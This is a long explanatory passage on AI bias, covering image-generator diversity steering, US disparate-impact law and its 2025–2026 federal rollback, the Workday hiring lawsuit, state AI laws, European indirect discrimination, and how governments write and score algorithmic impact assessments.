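The Gemini pictures became a leading example for people who think steering AI towards diversity sacrifices truth. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that DEI "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". A false picture of the past misinforms whoever trusts it, and a hidden change to a prompt gives users something they did not ask for. People who favour diversity have another reason to object, because a picture of a mixed-race, mixed-sex Senate in the 1800s hides the discrimination that kept women and most minorities out.

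The usual reply is that a model without such steering isn't neutral either, because its developer chose and filtered its training pictures. Image generators also tend to draw whatever fits a prompt best, which can exaggerate a pattern in the data. If 70% of the training pictures for a job show men, a generator that always draws the most typical case will show men every time. The phrase "a productive person" doesn't imply a white person, so the uncorrected pictures are inaccurate by the critics' own standard.

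Both sides have a point, but about different requests. When someone asks for German soldiers in 1943, the historical record largely settles what they should look like, and a developer has no good reason to add variety. The same applies when a user specifies a group. Raghavan's example is "a white veterinarian with a dog", which should produce exactly that.

Requests about the present are harder. A chatbot asked what share of chief executives are women should give the current figure, but a picture of "a CEO" can't show a percentage. Women held 5% of these posts in the largest US companies in 2018. If an image generator draws four CEOs at random in that proportion, the chance that all four are men is 0.95⁴, or 81%. Showing two women among the four would overstate women's share tenfold. The developer has to choose between reflecting the workforce and not reinforcing a stereotype, and should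 tell users which it has chosen.

For the prompt "someone walking a dog", no depiction of the person is more accurate than another. The generator usually has no information about the user, so showing a range of people is more likely to include what the user wanted. Developers can address the remaining objection, that prompts are rewritten secretly, by showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them change it.

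A developer should test requests for generic figures separately from requests for people in a specific historical setting. Google's aim of showing a range of people suited requests for dog walkers and footballers, but testing only those requests would not have revealed the errors in its images of soldiers from 1943.

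## What the law requires and forbids

An organisation that finds a disparity may break the law either by leaving it alone or by correcting it. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than the others and it feared a disparate-impact claim. Firefighters who had expected promotion then sued for disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled for them because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

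Since 1991, US law has forbidden employers to adjust scores on job tests, or to use different cut-offs, according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that tried to correct a biased hiring model by giving each group its own cut-off would probably break this rule. But one cut-off for everyone may select far fewer people from one group, and rejected applicants from that group can sue over the difference.

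### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. Before it took effect, the Duke Power company strictly segregated its jobs by race. On the day the law took effect, the company introduced a written test. It also required a high-school education for some jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with how well people did the work, and both shut out more Black than white workers. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could defend such a practice by showing that it related to job performance.

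In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, a selection method with a disparate impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, usually with a study linking it to job performance.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Wards Cove* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery with mostly nonwhite cannery workers and mostly white staff in other jobs. The Court said that such statistics were not enough, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the gap. It also left them to prove that the practice had no business justification. Congress reversed this second point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A claim now has three steps:

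1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

These steps suit AI fairly well. An applicant who cannot separate the parts of a decision process may challenge it as a whole, which helps when nobody can tell which feature of a model caused the harm. The second step tests whether the model predicts the right thing. The third makes it legally relevant to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps, although an applicant can seldom do so without the vendor's data.

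### The federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then announced that from 30 September 2025 it would stop investigating complaints based only on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

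On 9 June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer liable for the effects alone has a strong reason to watch and adjust its racial numbers, as New Haven did. The government may not order employers to discriminate by race, and the office argues that it may not pressure them to do so either.

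The opinion interprets Title VII as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination, borrowing from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting rights. This interpretation changes each step of a claim, though the opinion does not declare the statute itself void.

| Step | The 1991 Act | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The practice "causes a disparate impact". | The applicant must show that this practice, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the gap. |
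| Justification | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. | It need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful". Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to relate to the job. |
| Alternative | The employer refuses a less harmful alternative. | The alternative must work just as well and cost no more. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. |

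The Office of Legal Counsel also rejects the EEOC's guidelines encouraging affirmative action and its rules on validation, which list between 19 and 34 "essential" items for documenting a single study. The office does not address age discrimination law.

The opinion is persuasive about incentives, because the employer in *Ricci* did what it describes. Its reading of "business necessity" is much less convincing. Congress stated in 1991 that it wanted to restore the meaning the term had in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*, and "helpful" is a much weaker standard than "necessary". The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) objects that the analysis ignores that intent and more than fifty years of settled law.

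The opinion also leaves part of the employer's dilemma unresolved. An employer can still lose a lawsuit by refusing an equally good alternative with less impact. But the opinion treats even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and it does not explain how an employer could safely adopt the alternative for that purpose.

### Whom the opinion binds

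The opinion does not bind courts, and lawyers disagree about which federal agencies it binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds every federal agency. Either way, private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

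Other agencies have moved in the same direction. In August the Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That month it also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). If the proposal goes through, the four-fifths rule will lose its official source, though courts and statisticians could still use it.

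In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed, and that state laws apply regardless. They also argue that disparate-impact law does not demand equal results, because an employer can justify a disparity by the needs of the business. The guidance creates no new duties, but it shows that these states intend to keep enforcing existing ones. DCI Consulting lists California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois among the states that have put disparate impact into their own law. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group.

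This could change. Order 14281 directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides such state laws, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*.

### Equal treatment against equal opportunity

The case for equal treatment begins with the individual. Someone who loses a promotion because too many people of the same race passed the exam has suffered discrimination, even if that group has a high average. Gaps between groups have many causes, including schooling, location and choice of career, and an employer usually created none of them. If a gap alone puts the employer under suspicion, its easiest protection is hiring by quota. This harms applicants who had no part in past injustice and will probably never learn why they were rejected. AI makes the practice easier to hide because a developer can build the adjustment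 into training, where applicants can't see it.

Pressure to drop a requirement can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications before and after New Jersey and New York City barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. At the affected companies, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the bans and 43% more afterward, apparently because employers who could no longer ask about criminal records guessed from race instead.

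The case for equal opportunity starts with whether a hiring requirement is relevant to the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the legal question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" If it does, the employer may keep it, however large the gap in pass rates between groups. If it doesn't, qualified people lose work and the employer gains nothing. This rule protects everyone, since a white man can also challenge a pointless requirement. Giving the same test to people whom the state had sent to worse schools, as Duke Power did, is not equal treatment in any serious sense.

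Burrows adds that AI can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. A model has no motives, and its developers may never have thought about race, so a law that bans only intentional discrimination would miss the health-risk algorithm and most other known failures. It would also give companies a reason not to check their systems for bias.

Much depends on how often fear of liability leads employers to hire by quota and how often it leads them to drop useless requirements, and there is little good evidence on either. The equal-treatment argument is strongest against separate cut-offs for different groups. It is much weaker against replacing a bad proxy, because nobody is entitled to benefit from a measurement error. For AI especially, a law that forbade only intentional discrimination would leave too many people without a remedy.

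### When a vendor's software rejects people

Most employers buy their screening software, so rejected applicants may not know whom to blame. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was turned down every time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Workday replied that it was not the employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent". Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that Mobley alleged the customers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim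 Class Action*.

The case has since grown:

- In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 nationwide so that they could join the age claim.
- In January 2026 Workday argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, as two appeals courts have held. Lin disagreed.
- On 22 June she ruled that California's discrimination law can cover applicants in other states, because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also kept alive a claim that the software used gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants for procedural reasons.
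- On 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

These rulings decide only which claims may proceed. No court has found that the software discriminates. Workday says that the software looks only at qualifications, and that the company tests its products for harm to protected groups and does not make hiring decisions. The Justice Department's opinion has little effect on the case because private applicants brought it and their largest claim concerns age.

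Even so, the case matters to every vendor. If the agency theory survives, a developer could face claims from applicants at all its customers at once, which would give it a strong reason to test its product across all of them. Claims Journal notes that such lawsuits have been rare, perhaps because many applicants don't know that software screened them.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI discrimination in May 2024. It applied to systems that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans, housing, health care, insurance, education and similar matters. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact, and offer people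 an explanation and an appeal after an adverse decision.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with misgivings, pointing out that it regulated results regardless of intent. The legislature later delayed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025, the White House singled out the Act in an order against state AI laws, claiming that it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes.

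In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the Act, arguing among other things that it violated free speech by making developers shape their models' output to the state's views on fairness. The Justice Department joined the suit later that month and focused on an exception in the Act for systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It argued that the state violated the guarantee of equal protection by pressing companies to avoid disparities while allowing them to discriminate for causes the state favoured.

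In May, before the case reached a judgment, the legislature repealed the Act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Yes | Dropped |
| Telling people that a system is in use | Yes | Kept |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Kept |
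| Chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review | Yes | Kept |

Ordinary discrimination law still applies in Colorado, so a lender cannot use the new Act as a defence for a biased model. But the state has moved from requiring companies to look for bias to requiring them to give individuals information. Although an explanation can help someone whose income was recorded wrongly, it rarely reveals a disparity between groups, because each applicant sees only one decision.

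### California's limits on automated dismissal

California has also chosen procedural rights, in this case for current employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, but its successor, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026), the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline workers. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the personal data it used. The law covers public and private employers of any size (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

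CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows how much the legislature weakened the bill to pass it. Early drafts covered "deactivation" (cutting off a gig worker's account), gave workers a copy of the last 12 months of their data, and let them sue for damages. The final law gives workers only a description of the data, leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which may not deter a large company much.

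### "Woke AI" and federal contracts

Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, applies to language models that federal agencies buy, not to the hiring or credit models that private companies use. It sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model should not slant its answers towards what the order calls dogmas, such as DEI, and that developers should not build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Gemini did.

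The White House budget office turned these principles into contract terms in December 2025, in memo M-26-04. A vendor must give the agency its acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model, user guidance, and a way for users to report answers that breach the principles. Agencies can also ask for details such as how the vendor trained the model, what standing instructions the model has, and how it scored on bias tests. The memo discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its answers. If an agency cancels a contract because a vendor breached the terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

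Critics object that a rule that calls one side's ideas dogma is hardly neutral. They also point out that there is no agreed test of neutrality, so a cautious vendor may avoid anything an official might dislike. Most vendors sell much the same model to everyone, so this caution could also affect ordinary users. Defenders answer that the government may choose what it buys and can fairly object to hidden steering of a model's answers. In practice the memo mainly requires disclosure, which is also useful to people worried about bias against minorities. Its effect will depend on how agencies judge complaints, since a vendor can meet every disclosure rule and still not know which answers will make it lose the contract.

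### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination", and its place there is much more secure.

| | US federal law (Title VII) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to justify a neutral practice that disadvantages a group | Job related and consistent with business necessity | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means | A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
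| Preferring a candidate from an under-represented group | Unlawful with narrow exceptions, which the Justice Department now disputes | Permitted for women with equal qualifications, if the employer also considers each rival individually | Permitted as a tie-breaker between equally qualified candidates, but not as an automatic policy |

An employer's practice must be more than helpful to be proportionate. A court weighs the practice's benefit against its harm and considers whether a less harmful alternative would have been enough.

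Two European rulings would also help someone challenging a model whose workings are secret. In *Essop* (2017), British civil servants challenged a test they had to pass to be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the civil servants did not have to explain the gap, only show that the test put their group at a disadvantage. The employer could still try to justify the test. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

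Public bodies in Britain must also consider equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using live face recognition without first checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court ruled this way without finding that the software was biased, whereas most US law requires somebody to show harm first.

EU law also has gaps. It bars race discrimination at work and in services, but its rules on age, disability and religion cover only employment and training, so someone refused a loan because of their age has to rely on national law. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including impact assessments for some deployers. European law leaves more room to favour a disadvantaged group but still forbids direct discrimination, so a lender could not simply lower its approval cut-off for one ethnic group.

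### Acting on a disparity lawfully

In the United States, much depends on when an organisation acts. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of an exam people had already taken, but said that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test so that everyone has a fair opportunity. It is therefore legally safer to change an AI system before it scores any real applicants, for example by choosing a better target, removing a feature that doesn't predict performance, or collecting better data. All applicants are then assessed with the same model and cut-off.

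The law is less clear on whether an employer may choose the model with the smallest gap from several equally accurate ones. This resembles the design work that *Ricci* allows, and the third step of a disparate-impact claim gives employers a reason to do it. But the Justice Department might call the choice race-based if the gap was the reason for it, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question. An employer can reduce the risk by recording evidence that the chosen model predicts job performance at least as well as the others. That record would help it defend against both a disparate-impact claim and a claim that the choice was race-based.

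Employers that stop measuring their selection rates still face legal risk. Labour economists and lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* warn that the June opinion cannot shield employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. New York City also requires bias audits of many automated hiring tools. Rejected applicants can obtain an employer's selection rates through a lawsuit, so the employer is better off knowing them beforehand.

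## Writing an impact assessment

An impact assessment is a document in which an organisation sets out, before using a system, whom the system may harm and what the organisation will do about it. Canada and the United States require federal agencies to assess AI that makes or supports certain decisions about people, and the European Union will require some deployers to do so from December 2027. Colorado dropped a similar duty for private companies when it replaced its 2024 Act.

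Impact assessments come from environmental law. Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the effects of major projects, such as dams, before approving them. The Act does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option; in the Supreme Court's words, it prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Governments began to use similar assessments for privacy in the 1990s. Since 2018 the GDPR has required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before handling personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk.

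*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper written while Canada was planning its scheme, gives several reasons for extending impact assessment to AI. Assessments inform decisions, help organisations comply with the law and may win public confidence. They also provide evidence of due diligence, which can limit an organisation's liability. This last purpose can conflict with informing decisions, because an organisation that mainly wants evidence for its legal defence has little interest in finding problems.

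### From description to decision

Suppose a Canadian federal department wants software to screen 40,000 applications a year for a disability benefit. A model estimates whether each applicant is eligible and recommends approval, refusal or further review.

The department starts by describing the decision, the model's part in it, the data and the current process. It also needs to state a purpose specific enough that someone can later check whether it was met, such as "halve the average wait without increasing wrongful refusals" rather than "modernise the service".

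Next it lists the people affected, including applicants, relatives who depend on the benefit, carers who fill in the forms and officers whose work will change. The department should consult them while it can still change the design. It should not let staff speak for claimants, because outsiders tend to misjudge claimants' views. Claimants might point out, for example, that the medical form covers a single day, which works for a stable condition but not for one that comes and goes.

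The department then estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose a trial on old applications finds that the model wrongly recommends refusing 3% of people with stable conditions and 9% of people with fluctuating ones. If 8,000 of the 40,000 applicants have fluctuating conditions, the expected number of wrongful refusals each year is

8,000 × 9% + 32,000 × 3% = 720 + 960 = 1,680.

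People with fluctuating conditions make up a fifth of applicants but get 43% of the wrongful refusals. Severity depends on how much each person loses, how long the loss lasts, and whether the department can reverse it. Back pay replaces the money but not a home that someone lost in the meantime.

For each serious harm, the department chooses a remedy. It could redesign the form, or send every application that mentions a fluctuating condition to an officer. A named official then decides whether to go ahead, go ahead with conditions or stop. The first draft of the assessment should come before procurement, because the official has little real choice once the department has signed a contract for the software. Finally, the department publishes the assessment and revisits it on a fixed date, or sooner if the system or its use changes.

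### Scoring the benefits tool in Canada

Canada turns most of these steps into a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since April 2019, requires federal departments to complete the questionnaire for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the guide to the current version, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and each answer earns points. The last column below gives invented scores for the benefits tool.

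| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating; whether the system serves disadvantaged groups or affects disabled people | 22 | 13 |
| System | What it can do, who developed it and who is accountable | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its results, whether it keeps learning, how it uses protected traits | 15 | 9 |
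| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, equality, health and income; whether they last; how well it works for people with different combinations of traits | 52 | 32 |
| Data | Personal information, security, and steps to reduce bias and ensure accuracy | 55 | 31 |
| Raw impact score | | 169 | 96 |

The benefits tool has 96 of 169 points, or 56.8%, which is Level III ("high impact") on a scale of four.

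The department can also earn up to 77 mitigation points, of which ten are for consultation and 67 for measures such as checking data quality, keeping audit trails and offering a way to appeal. If it earns at least 80% of them, it may deduct 15% from the raw score. With 61 points it has 79.2% and gets no deduction. With 62 it has 80.5%, and its score becomes

96 × 0.85 = 81.6, or 48.3% of 169.

That is Level II ("moderate impact"). The same deduction lowered the raw score from 54 to 46 in a published assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada, which used an older version of the questionnaire. That system was also at Level II.

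The level determines the department's duties. This table gives the directive's rules on final decisions and approval as of April 2024.

| Level | Score | Outside experts who review the system | Who makes the final decision about a person | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None required | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | The system may | No special approval |
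| III | 51–75% | At least one | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, the department must also take legal advice before development starts, test and monitor results, give people a way to challenge decisions, and publish the assessment. Only a new assessment can lower the level, even if the department has carried out these duties.

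A single mitigation point therefore settles whether the department may let software refuse a disabled applicant without an officer making the decision. Any scheme with thresholds has some cases like this, but Canada's formula has stranger results too:

- A department that scored nothing for consultation could still earn 67 of the 77 mitigation points, or 87%, and take the full deduction.
- A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensibly cautious for mitigation, but for risk it rewards ignorance. If the benefits team could not answer questions worth 12 of its points, the raw score would fall to 84, or 49.7%, and the tool would reach Level II with no mitigation at all.
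- A system with the maximum 52 points for impact would still be at Level II if it scored no more than 32 of the other 117.

The main safeguard is peer review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to begin by checking the answers against the evidence, and to continue only after the department has dealt with any discrepancy. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review. A good reviewer would presumably notice that the benefits team had left its hardest questions unanswered. But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, and it can publish a plain-language summary in place of the full review. The guide has rules on conflicts of interest, and it recommends experts from outside the department but does not require them.

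### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires some deployers of AI systems to carry out an impact assessment. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must do so for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also carry one out. An ordinary private employer that screens résumés with AI does not have to, although hiring is a high-risk use.

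The deployer has to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms those groups may suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

The assessment produces no score, and no result automatically forbids the system. Consulting the people affected is optional. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the deployer sends its completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. The authority does not have to approve the assessment before the deployer starts using the system. Public bodies must also put a summary of their findings in an EU database.

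The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that summer postponed it to 2 December 2027. ECNL, a European group that works on civil-society law, objects in *AI Omnibus* that the EU made such changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation. The assessment template is still a draft. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the European Commission invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try the template on their own systems.

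The amendments also let a deployer copy or cross-refer to parts of its data protection assessment. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes the decision to keep the impact assessment duty but warns that reusing this material could narrow the assessment to data protection. Reuse avoids duplicate work, but the risk is real, because a benefits tool that handles personal data lawfully can still refuse people who are entitled to support.

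*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note that is not official EU guidance, sets out a method for EU-funded researchers that avoids some of the problems with Canada's points. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Good data security therefore could not offset a severe effect on disabled applicants' access to benefits. Two assessors may disagree about what counts as severe, and there is no total for ranking projects, but these drawbacks seem worth accepting for a decision about one system.

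### International guidance

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its committee on AI adopted the method as non-binding guidance in November 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) published it in April with practical materials for public and private bodies.

HUDERIA starts with a context analysis, in which assessors gather information about the system's setting, design and use. They also make an early judgement on whether AI is a suitable solution, which Article 27 does not require. They then engage the people affected, rate the harms and write a mitigation plan. They judge severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. A benefits agency could use HUDERIA to fill in the EU template more thoroughly than the law requires.

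The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, covers how to make impact assessments part of an organisation's routine. It gives guidance on when to do an assessment, who should take part, who approves it, which uses need extra scrutiny and what to record. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Companies cannot be certified against it because it contains only recommendations. They can be certified against a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a process for assessing impacts. That certification is evidence that a company has such a process, but it does not show that the company's hiring model, for example, is fair.

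### The duty on US agencies

The White House budget office's April 2025 memo, M-25-21, applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. A tool that screened disability claims for a federal agency would normally qualify.

Before using such a system, the agency must write down the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The assessment must also include a schedule for reassessment, comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not work on the system, and an official's signed acceptance of the risk. Under the Biden administration's memo, which this one replaced, agencies also had to assess a system's effect on equity and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The new memo dropped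 those specific instructions, although unlawful discrimination would still count as an effect on civil rights.

Agencies had until April 2026 to make existing systems comply with the memo or stop using them, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. It is difficult for outsiders to judge how well agencies complied, because the memo does not require them to publish the assessments, and the safeguards in their published yearly lists of AI uses are self-reported. Someone applying for benefits can therefore learn from a list that the agency assessed a tool, but not whether the assessment was good.

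| Scheme | Binding? | Check by someone outside the project | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Yes, for federal departments | Expert review from Level II upwards | The final assessment, and the review or a summary |
| EU Article 27 | Yes, from December 2027, for some deployers | A regulator receives the results | A summary, for public bodies |
| HUDERIA | No | Depends on who adopts it | Depends on who adopts it |
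| ISO/IEC 42005 | No | None required | Whatever the organisation chooses |
| US memo M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | A reviewer inside the agency | Summaries of waivers, and yearly lists of AI uses |

### Whether assessments change anything

There is little direct evidence that assessments make AI systems fairer. Canada could provide some, because its departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again just before launch, and comparing the two would show what changed in between. But departments have to publish only the second, so an outsider who reads that a system has an appeals process can't tell whether the assessment led to it.

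Researchers can more easily check whether departments file assessments at all. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early report in *The Globe and Mail* that departments had submitted only one, which came from the Treasury Board itself. In 2021 *The Globe* reported that the Department of National Defence had used AI services without completing an assessment, even though the services were meant to help recruit more diverse executives.

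Filing has improved since, though probably not enough. In 2024 a register compiled by researchers at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools across the federal government, but fewer than 20 assessments were public. This gap overstates how many assessments were missing, because many of the tools did not make or support decisions about individuals, and the directive exempted systems from before April 2020.

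Some published assessments concern high-stakes benefits. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists one for software that supports decisions on veterans' disability benefits and another for their mental health benefit. An *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for Employment Insurance covers machine learning meant to reduce the work of recalculating unemployment benefits.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges. An assessment published after launch comes too late for outsiders to influence the design. In testimony to Parliament recorded by openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive gave another reason for uneven results. Departments had asked what standard they needed to meet, but nobody had developed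 one.

Most known cases of governments stopping a system involve outside pressure. In 2020 the UK Home Office suspended a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, after campaigners took the department to court. Such cases may make assessments look less useful than they are, since projects dropped early seldom become public. Assessments create a public record that would not otherwise exist, but nobody has yet established how often they change a system.

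### Criticisms and replies

Self-scoring is the most obvious weakness. The people who answer the questions usually want the project to go ahead, and Research Money reports criticism that Canada's impact score leaves room for interpretation. Defenders can reply that the project team knows the system best and that reviewers check its answers, but the quality of that check depends on what the reviewers can access. Under Canada's guide, they are not expected to reproduce the system's results, so they may have to accept the department's own bias tests. A reviewer of the benefits tool would learn far more by running the model on a sample of old applications than by reading a description of the test.

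Impact assessments often leave out the people affected. In Canada they can be left out with little effect on the score, in Europe consultation is optional, and the peer review guide only recommends including them "where possible". Claimants don't need to be able to judge an algorithm to say which mistakes would hurt most and what the forms fail to record. Without that information, estimates of severity are guesswork.

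Critics also call assessments a paper exercise. A 2025 version of the start page for the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* listed a completion time of at least 35 minutes. That covers filling in the form but not gathering the facts, and a department in a hurry could treat the two as the same. European groups expect a similar problem. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes guidance meant to stop Article 27 from becoming a formal compliance exercise.

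The best defence of impact assessments is that even a poor one gives outsiders something to challenge. When the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition, it also found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient. Without a legal duty to write one, the judges would have had no document to examine. But outsiders can only challenge an assessment if they have access to it, which is a strong argument for Canada's rule on publication and against the American practice.

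The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* propose a more demanding scheme for public bodies, with an expert audit, publication, repeat assessments, a supervisory authority and a way for people to complain. They also list some systems that always need an assessment and others that never do, so that officials can focus on the systems that matter.

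A strong assessment compares the system with the current process and with options that don't use AI. It gives error rates for each group and identifies where there is too little data to know them. A weak assessment typically contains sentences like "The model may contain bias, which we will monitor." The benefits department should instead write that the model wrongly refuses 9% of people with fluctuating conditions, and that officers will decide all their applications until the rate falls below a stated figure. It should also say who will switch the model off if the rate doesn't fall below that figure.

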